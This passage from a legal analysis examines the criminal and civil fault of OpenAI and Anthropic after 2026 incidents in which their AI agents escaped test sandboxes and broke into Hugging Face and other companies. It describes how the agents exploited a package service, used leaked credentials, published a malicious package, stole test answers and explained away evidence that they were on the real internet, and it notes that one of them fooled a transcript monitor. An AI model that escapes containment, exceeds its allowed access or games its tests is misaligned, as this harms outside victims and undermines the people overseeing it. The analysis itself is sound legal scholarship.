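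Like the apprentice, an AI agent carries out someone else's project, chooses some of the steps itself and cannot be guilty of anything. But the rule refers to a "person", and the Code's definition of that word does not include software. The states that explain who counts as innocent describe human beings. *2022 Colorado Code* (2022) includes someone who escapes guilt because of duress. The comment to Guam's version, *Guilt Established by Causing or Aiding Innocent Party*, cites California's list of young children, the insane, the drunk and people acting under duress. A judge could stretch "irresponsible person" to cover a program, but the rule of lenity weighs against it.

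A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2(b), punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if he did it himself. Its text does not specify that a person must carry out the act, so it suits software better. But it requires willfulness, which a lab that was trying to contain its agent would deny.

The requirement of a guilty state of mind is a larger obstacle than the word "person". The innocent-agent rule attributes the apprentice's act to the builder, but the builder himself must have a guilty mind. If he had made the same honest mistake as the apprentice, the rule would not make him guilty. A lab employee who tells an agent to break into a competitor's server has the necessary intent, but a prosecutor would hardly need the rule against him, because he is using the agent as a tool, as a burglar uses a crowbar. When an agent escapes from a test, the prosecutor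 needs a way to attribute the act, but the rule fails because nobody at the lab intended the entry.

If a hacking statute required only recklessness about unauthorized entry, recklessness would also be enough under the Code's innocent-agent rule, which requires only the kind of culpability "sufficient for the commission of the offense". A legislature that wanted to use the rule against labs would have to extend it to software and lower the mental state required for unauthorized access. If it only extended the rule, a prosecutor would still have to prove that someone at the lab meant the agent to get in.

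## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: purpose, knowledge and recklessness tested

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a good test of the standards of fault because OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts of it. OpenAI's technical report, released in August, is the fullest. OpenAI was investigating itself and had a strong incentive to present its conduct favorably, so the report's admissions deserve more weight than its excuses.

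### What OpenAI was testing and what its staff knew

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to attack practice targets inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet connection. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

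OpenAI ran the test without its classifiers, the programs that stop its commercial models from doing dangerous hacking, to measure everything the models could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. The report presents removing the classifiers as the company's normal practice for such tests and does not name anyone who approved it.

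The agents' one remaining link to the outside was indirect, an internal service that OpenAI let them use to fetch the software packages they needed from the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in this service and used it to get onto the internet. There they collected passwords and access keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They used these, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to break in and look for the answers to the test. They gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets.

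Press accounts give different lengths for the attack. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

Fault depends mainly on what people at OpenAI knew at each stage. The dates below come from the company's report.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
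|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, one team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the package service | An alert led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service with fixes and told its maker about the flaw |
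| July 7–8 | Got back onto the internet | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19–21 | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | After an alert on July 19, staff began stopping the tests. They told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |

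Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, writes that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. But according to the technical report, OpenAI's own alert came first, its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face's answers confirmed the connection. In both accounts, nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening.

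OpenAI also asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent review. METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at July 7 to 13. That period excludes the June decision to let the test continue and the discovery of the takeover on July 5, which probably matter more to OpenAI's fault than anything the agents did later.

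### Purpose

Nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. It didn't help the company, because an agent that steals the answers ruins the measurement. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Malice is not the legal test, though. Robert Morris had none, but he did want his worm to enter other people's computers.

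A prosecutor might argue that the test itself shows purpose, since OpenAI told its agents to break into things. Criminal law often lets intent transfer from one victim to another. A man who shoots at one person and kills someone else can still be charged with murder, and section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code has such a rule for harm to people and property.

However, intent can transfer only if it was criminal to begin with. If the builder sets out to cut a dead line with its owner's permission and his drill slips into the neighbor's live cable, he has no criminal intent to transfer. OpenAI likewise had the right to attack its own practice targets. Under the approach Kash Patel described to Congress, this lack of criminal intent would end the criminal case.

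### Knowledge

Under the Model Penal Code, a lab knows that its agents will commit a break-in only if it is practically certain they will, even if it doesn't want them to. The best date to examine is July 7, when OpenAI resumed its tests. Some of its staff knew by then that agents had taken over the package service, and some had seen agents on the internet in May. They could reasonably have expected the agents to try to get out again. But the agents still had to defeat the repaired service, look for other people's passwords and get into another company's systems. It's hard to believe that anyone was practically certain they would do all of this.

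Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, takes a stricter view. He told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do, and that after the second, third or fourth, a repeat is "at a minimum knowing". He is right that a company can no longer deny knowing that it could happen, but that is awareness of a risk, which is what recklessness requires.

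His argument gets stronger as incidents accumulate. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a large enough batch of tests almost always produces an escape, a lab can be practically certain that an agent will escape without knowing where it will end up. But an admission made months later does not show what anyone knew on July 7. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) notes that several other hacks came to light only after July, including a May attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software.

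Federal prosecutors must also follow Justice Department policy. The department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, sets three conditions for charging someone with access without authorization: no one with the power to permit the access had done so under any circumstances, the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized "at the time of the defendant's conduct", and the prosecution would serve the department's goals for enforcing the CFAA.

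OpenAI clearly had no permission to enter Hugging Face's internal systems, so a prosecutor could meet the first condition. The second condition, awareness, is harder to meet. The manual suggests proving it through technical barriers, warnings to stay out, or the defendant's own words and behavior. The agents ran into plenty of barriers at Hugging Face, but no OpenAI employee did. Hugging Face couldn't warn OpenAI because it didn't know who the intruder was. OpenAI's staff learned the relevant facts on July 20, a week after the intrusion had ended. Perplexity would be in a much worse position under this test because it had received Amazon's warnings.

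The department's goals give reasons both to prosecute and to decline. Under the manual, a new kind of crime or a novel technique weighs in favor of prosecution, because deterrence then matters more. The manual also instructs prosecutors to decline a case if the defendant was doing, and intended, good-faith security research. OpenAI was doing security research of a sort, but the definition covers entering a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The agents entered Hugging Face to steal answers, so OpenAI would do better to argue that it never meant to enter at all.

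The manual is not law, so a defendant cannot enforce it, a private plaintiff can ignore it, and the department can rewrite it. Prosecutors are still unlikely to disregard it, because they must consult the department's computer crime section before they bring a CFAA charge.

### Willful blindness

Perhaps OpenAI would have known about the break-in if it had looked harder. The leading case on deliberate ignorance is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a patent dispute that the Supreme Court decided in 2011. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB, using a model sold outside the United States that carried no American patent marking. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and told Pentalpha that its product did not infringe any.

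The Court held that Pentalpha had been willfully blind and that willful blindness counted as knowledge. Under the test from this decision, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. The case was civil, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law, and judges now apply its test in criminal cases.

The Court also rejected the lower court's looser test, which asked whether the defendant had been deliberately indifferent to a known risk. It wanted to keep willful blindness separate from recklessness. OpenAI's conduct comes closest to meeting that rejected test. On June 27 its responders traced the suspicious activity to the ExploitGym test, and on-call staff decided not to stop it. They had looked at the problem and underestimated it. On July 5 they investigated further, shut the service down, and reported the flaw to its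 maker the next day. This conduct suggests that they were not trying to avoid learning the facts.

The answer would be different if someone at OpenAI had suspected in May that agents were getting into other companies' computers and had told the team not to check the logs. No published account describes anything like that, but most of the evidence that would settle the matter is in OpenAI's internal messages. The California Attorney General complains that the company has answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

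### Recklessness

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign suggests recklessness, because a person has to have seen the sign to ignore it, while missing one is negligence at most.

OpenAI's report gives some support to each, depending on the employee. The responders saw on June 27 that agents were using the package service to reach other systems, and on July 5 that agents had taken it over. Another team had seen forbidden internet access in May. The leaders in charge of incident response did not realize that the agents had built a message board or understand why it mattered. If the person who approved the restart had read the responders' findings, that person knew agents could defeat part of their containment. But a prosecutor would also have to show that the person was aware of a danger to other companies, not just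 to OpenAI's own network.

Recklessness also requires a substantial risk. OpenAI can argue that it fixed the flaw it had found. It removed a password that the agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable routes and limited the requests agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. The agents then used a different flaw, which nobody had known about.

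This defense is weaker than it sounds, because ExploitGym exists to measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws. A lab that relies on complicated software to contain such a model, days after agents broke that same software, should not be surprised when they break it again. The agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed. That outcome alone doesn't prove that an escape was likely, but the risk was plainly not remote. The risk of a break-in at another company was smaller, but agents that had been told to solve hacking problems and had been caught cheating were unlikely to use internet access harmlessly.

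Some of what made the test dangerous became clear only later. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that unsolved group. OpenAI also found that it had inadvertently rewarded similar behavior during training, when agents got credit for answers they had reached by going outside their permitted limits. These findings help show that the risk was large, but not that anyone at OpenAI saw it in July.

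The hardest question for OpenAI is whether the risk was justified. Its tests have value, since a lab needs to know what a model can do without safeguards in order to design good ones. That was a good reason to turn off the classifiers, which would have blocked the activity OpenAI wanted to measure, but not to leave the agents unwatched. Reading an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble doesn't make the agent worse at hacking, and OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents this way. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

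The package service is also hard to defend. The agents may have needed software packages, but OpenAI could probably have given them a fixed collection on a machine with no route to the internet. The missing instructions are harder to judge. OpenAI found that agents could become over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when it gave them ChatGPT's instructions and software setup. But a more cautious agent might have scored lower on the test, and OpenAI was trying to find the upper limit of the agents' abilities.

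Finally, the Code requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California was singling the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. If other careful labs tested their models the same way, OpenAI's method is harder to call a gross deviation. But common practice doesn't explain the decision to resume the tests two days after responders found that agents had taken over the service between them and the internet.

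That decision is the best evidence of recklessness. If the person who made it knew about the takeover and about the internet access in May, a jury could reasonably find that they consciously disregarded the risk to outsiders. If they had heard only that a service had crashed and engineers had repaired it, the fault looks more like negligence. OpenAI has not said who made the decision or what that person had been told.

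### Why recklessness does not support a charge today

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argued in August 2026 that a prosecutor could already use these facts. In their account, OpenAI took a model that was very good at hacking, told it to exploit software, deliberately switched off its safeguards and left it with some internet access. They argue that this could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk under section 1030(a)(5)(B), the CFAA's offense of reckless damage, whether one blames a rogue AI or human overconfidence.

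There is a decent argument that OpenAI was reckless. But the offense punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer and "recklessly causes damage", so recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access.

A prosecutor could point to the instruction to exploit software, but OpenAI gave that instruction for practice targets. The prosecutor could also ask the jury to infer intent from the missing safeguards, but removing a safeguard shows only that OpenAI accepted a risk. If accepting a risk were the same as intending the result, Congress would not have needed two different words in one sentence. The Ninth Circuit's view of agents as tools gives some support to a third argument, that the agents' entry was OpenAI's own act, but this would establish only the access and not the intent.

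Even the damage is open to dispute, since copying files alone may not impair any data or system. The agents also modified a private code repository and ran their own programs on Hugging Face's systems, which might count as damage. The basic access offense in section 1030(a)(2) fits the facts better because it doesn't require damage, but it requires intentional access. A private suit under section 1030(g) based on either offense, which Cohen and colleagues suggest as another route, would also require intentional access.

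Leonard Bailey thinks the present statute does not support a charge, and his opinion carries extra weight because he used to run a unit in the computer crime section, which prosecutors must consult. He also told Johnson that amending the law might not help, since hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. This seems less persuasive, because Congress could make reckless access a crime for everybody without mentioning AI. It would then have to make sure that the law did not cover ordinary users who enter the wrong account by accident.

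Bailey and Cohen's group disagree partly because they were asked to do different things. Bailey was discussing whether to bring a charge, which a prosecutor must eventually prove beyond a reasonable doubt. Cohen and colleagues were warning companies about a "plausible theory", which can be expensive even if it fails. In one of their two main precedents, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, the court decided only that the plaintiff had alleged enough for his case to continue. Bailey's view is the better reading of the statute.

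Cohen and colleagues also advise companies to record every decision to reduce an agent's safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it, because such a record can be an effective defense against a charge of recklessness. The record can help if the reasons in it are good, but it also proves that the company saw the risk, which is normally the hardest thing for a prosecutor to establish.

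### What Executive Order 14409 can change

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026, about five weeks before the break-in. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and the identity fraud and wire fraud laws against people who use AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". This includes anyone who uses AI agents to obtain data unlawfully, if someone then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

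An order like this can move investigators and money toward AI cases, and it may encourage a prosecutor to take on a difficult one. Cohen and colleagues go further, writing that the order and the incidents together may expose companies to prosecutions and lawsuits they did not have to fear earlier in the year. The risk of an investigation may well have increased, but the order does not change what counts as a crime, because only Congress can create a federal offense. The order is aimed at people who access computers *illegally*, and the CFAA determines which access is illegal.

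Under Section 5, the government must also carry out the order consistently with existing law, and the order gives nobody a right that a court could enforce against the government. The Attorney General could make a case like this one easier to bring by loosening the department's charging policy, which is an internal rule. But the judge would still have to instruct the jury that the access must have been intentional.

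### Suits and inquiries

The Record reported that Hugging Face had notified law enforcement of the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. On September 24, ABC News reported that the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation into the AI hacks. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that his department will investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. No federal charge over the Hugging Face break-in had become public by mid-November, when California sued.

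State officials have been more active. In early August, fifteen state attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa told OpenAI to preserve all material about the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). This is useful because a case about fault depends on old messages and logs. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight had violated consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Members of a Senate subcommittee have also sent the company questions, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

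The September suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology does rely on a hacking law, California's computer-access statute. The group sues through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. Constantin reports that the complaint also cites AB 316, a California law that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

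AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from simply blaming its agents, but OpenAI could still argue that none of its employees knew the agents would enter Hugging Face. The computer-access statute applies to a person who acts "knowingly", and AB 316 doesn't remove that requirement. The group is therefore likely to have much the same difficulty proving knowledge as a federal prosecutor, though with a lower burden of proof.

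California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on different grounds on November 16. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, and of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. Stanciuc reports that Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

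Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, but he describes the attack itself as "entirely foreseeable", which is the language of negligence. OpenAI's own report helps prove the first allegation, since the company chose to run its tests without classifiers. Neither claim requires Bonta to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to break in.

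## Anthropic's three intrusions, 2026: negligence and the effect of earlier warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen several warnings before their agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic says its staff had seen none when its Claude models broke into three organizations' systems, because the staff believed their tests had no internet connection. If that is true, recklessness is hard to prove, and the main question is whether Anthropic was negligent.

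### An internet connection nobody knew about

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information, the "flag". An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were online, and neither company knew it. When the models had trouble with their practice targets, they attacked real systems, mostly through ordinary weaknesses such as bad passwords. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to exploit a flaw to get out of the test environment.

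The earliest of the three intrusions happened in April, and nobody noticed any of them until late July. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic started checking on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had identified the three intrusions by July 24. Of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, six had led to a break-in, four of them at the same company. Anthropic notified the victims on July 27. The two it could reach had not detected anything.

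In a follow-up report in September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January, which the July search had missed. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside research group. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The table draws on both reports.

| Model | How it reached a real organization | What it did there |
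|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (January) | It broke its own practice target, could not abandon the task because the command failed, and found a stranger's machine | Gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's personal information |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user records and deleted a user's account |
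| Mythos 5 | It published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it | Used credentials leaked by a security company's scanner to enter that company's database |
| Internal research model | Its practice target shut down after 24 hours, so it scanned about 9,000 others | Broke into a company's application, then stopped once it recognized that the company was real |

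The September report also corrects the July report's claim that the models mistook their victims for part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 had recognized the company as real but assumed that it was allowed to attack it, and Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic calls the models' conduct "recklessness", but a model can't be a defendant, and its doubts can't be attributed to the lab until a person reads them. Nobody at Anthropic was watching when Mythos 5 wrote, early in its run, that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay".

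### Why an unnoticed risk points to negligence

A reckless person sees a risk and takes it anyway. Someone who honestly believes that a machine is offline has not seen the risk that it will attack strangers, even if that risk should have been obvious. Anthropic's claim that it didn't know is plausible, although it has a clear motive for saying so. A spoiled test was as useless to Anthropic as it was to OpenAI, and Anthropic halted its tests the day it found the first signs.

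A prosecutor would look for someone at the company who didn't know all the facts but knew enough to worry. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. A company-wide security drive that began in April had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". If an engineer had warned in the spring that nobody was checking Irregular's network settings, and a manager had gone ahead anyway, that manager could have been reckless. Neither the July nor the August post describes such a warning. If nobody considered the risk, the fault is negligence.

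Anthropic knew of milder cases of the same conduct, which it had described in the reports it publishes with new models. For example, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had searched for user credentials by improper means. But those cases showed what a model might do if it had access to outside systems, and Anthropic's staff thought the model had no such access.

The negligence could be criminal only if the lapse was gross, which a civil claim does not require. There is a respectable argument that it was. Anthropic had removed the safeguards from models that were good at hacking and told them to hack. Each run that ended in a break-in involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which was plenty of time for someone to notice. But Anthropic had hired a specialist firm and monitored some of its own riskier tests. It also wasn't the only customer with this problem. Meta blamed a misconfiguration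 by Irregular for giving one of Meta's models internet access, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

A jury could go either way, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt. The CFAA has no offense of negligent access in any case, so a civil claim is much more realistic.

### A civil claim by one of the victims

If the company that Opus 4.7 mistook for its target sued Anthropic for negligence, it would have to prove that Anthropic owed it a duty of care, that Anthropic breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Experts quoted by the Independent Tribune expect such cases to depend mostly on whether the lab took precautions against foreseeable harm.

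Anthropic could object that it owed the company no duty of care because the two had no relationship. This objection is weak if the company suffered property damage, since drivers owe a duty of care to strangers too. It is much stronger if the company lost only money.

Breach depends on what a careful lab would have done at the time, and hindsight makes it easy to set that standard too high. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify before every test that the environment has no internet access. It also asks them to let the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the task can be solved, state which systems are off limits, and monitor each run live. Not every careful lab would have thought of all this in the spring of 2026. Courts also generally refuse to treat a safety improvement after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, because doing so would discourage defendants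 from making improvements.

Checking the connection, by contrast, requires no insight into AI, only the ordinary caution of someone about to run hacking software on a machine they have been told is offline. Anthropic or Irregular could have tried to load an outside web page from the test machine. Anthropic puts careful checks of internet access first among the measures that could have prevented the intrusions or made them less likely.

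Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York harbor after a tug's crew adjusted its mooring lines, and the barge's attendant, who might have saved it, had been ashore since the previous day. Hand reasoned that a person is negligent if he fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

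A lab can protect every run in an environment by checking its connection once, so the cost of that check should be weighed against the expected loss across all the runs. In Anthropic's case, P is tiny for a single run, since six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. If each break-in cost its victim $50,000, the expected loss would be roughly $2 per run, which would justify hardly any precaution. Over 100,000 runs, the expected loss at the same rate would exceed $200,000, far more than the cost of an hour of an engineer's time. The $50,000 figure is invented, but the conclusion holds even if it is much too high.

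Anthropic would argue that Irregular was at fault, because Irregular built the environment and chose the fictional company's name. A business is usually not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, though there are exceptions for unusually dangerous work. But the plaintiff could blame Anthropic for its own omissions, since it ran its models in an environment it had not checked and did not watch them. In Hand's case, the barge's owner bore part of the loss even though the tug's crew had handled the lines. The plaintiff could also sue Irregular, and the two defendants could then bring claims against each other.

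Causation is easy to show for the open connection, because the company would have been safe without it. It is harder to show for the other precautions, but Anthropic has produced evidence that plaintiffs rarely get. Its researchers replayed parts of the transcript, some with small changes. Opus 4.7 acted against the real site in about 69% of the unmodified replays, and in none of those with an added operator's note forbidding access. A plaintiff could use this to argue that one line of instructions would have prevented the attack.

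The same research would help Anthropic against the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered. A monitor that reviewed transcripts afterward would probably have missed that intrusion, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. So the security company couldn't win just by proving that Anthropic didn't use such a monitor. Anthropic might also seek reduced damages by arguing that the company's scanner should not have leaked its credentials.

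The largest obstacle is that courts in negligence cases generally deny compensation for purely economic loss, meaning financial harm that does not follow from an injury to the plaintiff's person or property. In 2019, the California Supreme Court applied this rule to a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles. Local businesses that lost customers when thousands of residents moved away could not recover their lost income in negligence. The usual justification is that financial harm from an accident spreads with no natural stopping point.

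The company in our example would mostly claim financial losses, such as investigators' fees, staff time, and business lost when its users found out. It could argue that the deleted account and altered records are property damage, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. A better argument is that its claim falls outside the reason for the rule, which is to avoid liability to everyone who loses money indirectly. The shops near Aliso Canyon lost business because other people had left, whereas Claude entered this company's own system. A court might accept this argument, but the company can't rely on it.

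The CFAA would cover the cost of the investigation, but only if the access was intentional, so the victim may be unable to recover that cost under either law.

### What AB 316 changes

Anthropic might also argue that Claude, not Anthropic, decided to attack a real company. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, was written to stop that argument. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

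Without a law like AB 316, a lab could argue that its agent's decision was a new cause that broke the link between the lab's carelessness and the damage. Courts sometimes accept this argument when a third person commits an unexpected crime. For example, a landlord who leaves a gate unlocked may not be liable for what an intruder does. AB 316 prevents a lab from making the same argument about its own software.

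That leaves the standard of fault unchanged. The plaintiff must still prove that the lab was careless, and the Independent Tribune notes that a defendant may still argue that its conduct did not lead to the injury or that others share the blame. The defendant may also argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the agent did. Judges will have to distinguish this argument from the forbidden defense, which it closely resembles. A lab cannot defend itself by saying that Claude chose to do it, but it can still argue that no careful lab would have expected Claude to do it, because that argument concerns what the lab should have known.

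Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's complaint against OpenAI invokes AB 316 and argues that OpenAI was "both the developer and deployer" of the agents and "thus responsible". But a defendant who has lost one defense has not necessarily done anything wrong. The conclusion would follow directly only under strict liability, which AB 316 does not impose. AB 316 also does not affect the CFAA. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points out that the statute applies to civil liability and does not change federal criminal law. Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Anthropic has itself warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

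### How an earlier incident changes the fault

Past incidents make future ones easier to foresee, which raises the standard of care for every lab, including those that have never had an incident. A lab could say in April 2026 that it had never heard of an agent breaking out of a test and into a stranger's systems, but not by September, after disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and a report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) describes the incidents as closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. This is convincing for an open internet connection that nobody tested, but less so for an escape through an unknown flaw.

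Recklessness requires more than foreseeability, because somebody at the lab must actually have seen the risk. An incident can only prove this from the day somebody there learned of it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's list of misbehaving agents contained 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June. OpenAI did not discover many of these cases until months later, so the list is not a long run of ignored warnings. On June 26, for example, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September, so the incident cannot show that its staff were aware of the risk in July.

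Another agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In its written reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical, and an automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. OpenAI's computers held ample evidence of a problem, but storing a transcript does not make any person aware of its contents. The transcript may be good evidence of negligence if a careful lab would have read it.

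The same is true of Anthropic's January intrusion. The model had got out by the same route that the internal research model later used. If someone had read the January transcript promptly, Anthropic would have known about the open connection before any of the three intrusions it disclosed in July. This is probably the best evidence that Anthropic was negligent, but it is not evidence of recklessness, because nobody had read the transcript.

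Plaintiffs have begun to argue that AI companies had earlier warnings. The September suit against OpenAI alleges that the company knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. In November, four advocacy groups sued five AI companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. Even if that allegation is true, the number of incidents proves little about anyone's state of mind. The complaint's examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall, and an engineer could not have learned from either that a test machine was online. A plaintiff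 has to show which incidents the staff knew about, when the staff learned of them, and how closely those incidents resembled the later one.

Suppose Anthropic had restarted the same exercises in August without checking the connection, and a model had broken into a fourth company. Anthropic's conduct would naturally be described as reckless, because its staff would have done exactly what they did in April but could no longer say that the danger had not occurred to them. Anthropic could still dispute whether the risk was substantial or justified, but it would have a hard time explaining why it had skipped such an easy check.

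Anthropic paused the tests and added isolation checks and live monitoring before it resumed them. If a model now escaped through an unknown flaw in a sealed environment, the July intrusions would be weaker evidence against the company because it had acted on them. Alston & Bird take a similar view of the CFAA. They say knowledge or intent is hard to prove when an agent does something unexpected, but could be easier to prove if a company ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or failed to respond to repeated signs of a problem.

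### Whether repetition amounts to knowledge

Elimu Kajunju told Johnson he would say that a lab that lets such an intrusion happen again acts knowingly. Knowing that harm can happen, though, is different from being practically certain that it will. Every driver knows that cars can kill people, but almost none is practically certain of killing someone on a given trip.

Anthropic reported six break-ins in 141,006 runs. If a lab repeated the same tests unchanged, and each run carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one break-in in *n* runs would be 1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^n. That is about 0.004% for one run, about 35% for 10,000 runs and nearly 99% for 100,000 runs. The real chances for the large batches would be lower because the risks were not independent, as four of the six break-ins came from one badly designed exercise.

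An engineer who starts one run is therefore far from practically certain of an intrusion, even if he has read every incident report. Kajunju's argument is stronger when applied to a lab that orders 100,000 more runs without fixing anything. Not knowing whose computers the agents would enter would be a poor excuse, since the same ignorance did not protect Robert Morris from conviction.

Whether a court should treat certainty about a batch of tests as knowledge is a harder question, because the same reasoning would also apply to careful labs. Suppose a lab seals its test machines, monitors every run and cuts the risk of a break-in to one in a million per run. If it then runs ten million tests, it can still be practically certain of a break-in. The Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge has no exception for people who took every sensible precaution or had an excellent reason to proceed.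 Recklessness covers only unjustifiable risks, so a court could use it to distinguish this lab from one that left a known connection open, which it could not do under Kajunju's argument.

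## Bank of New England, 1987: adding up what a company's employees know

A prosecutor trying to show that OpenAI or Anthropic was reckless would normally have to find one person there who had seen the danger. At a large lab, the warning signs may be scattered among people who never discuss them. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury add up what a company's employees knew and treat the total as the company's own knowledge. That ruling is the best authority for a prosecutor who can't find a single guilty employee, although later courts have narrowed it considerably.

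### How a company commits a crime

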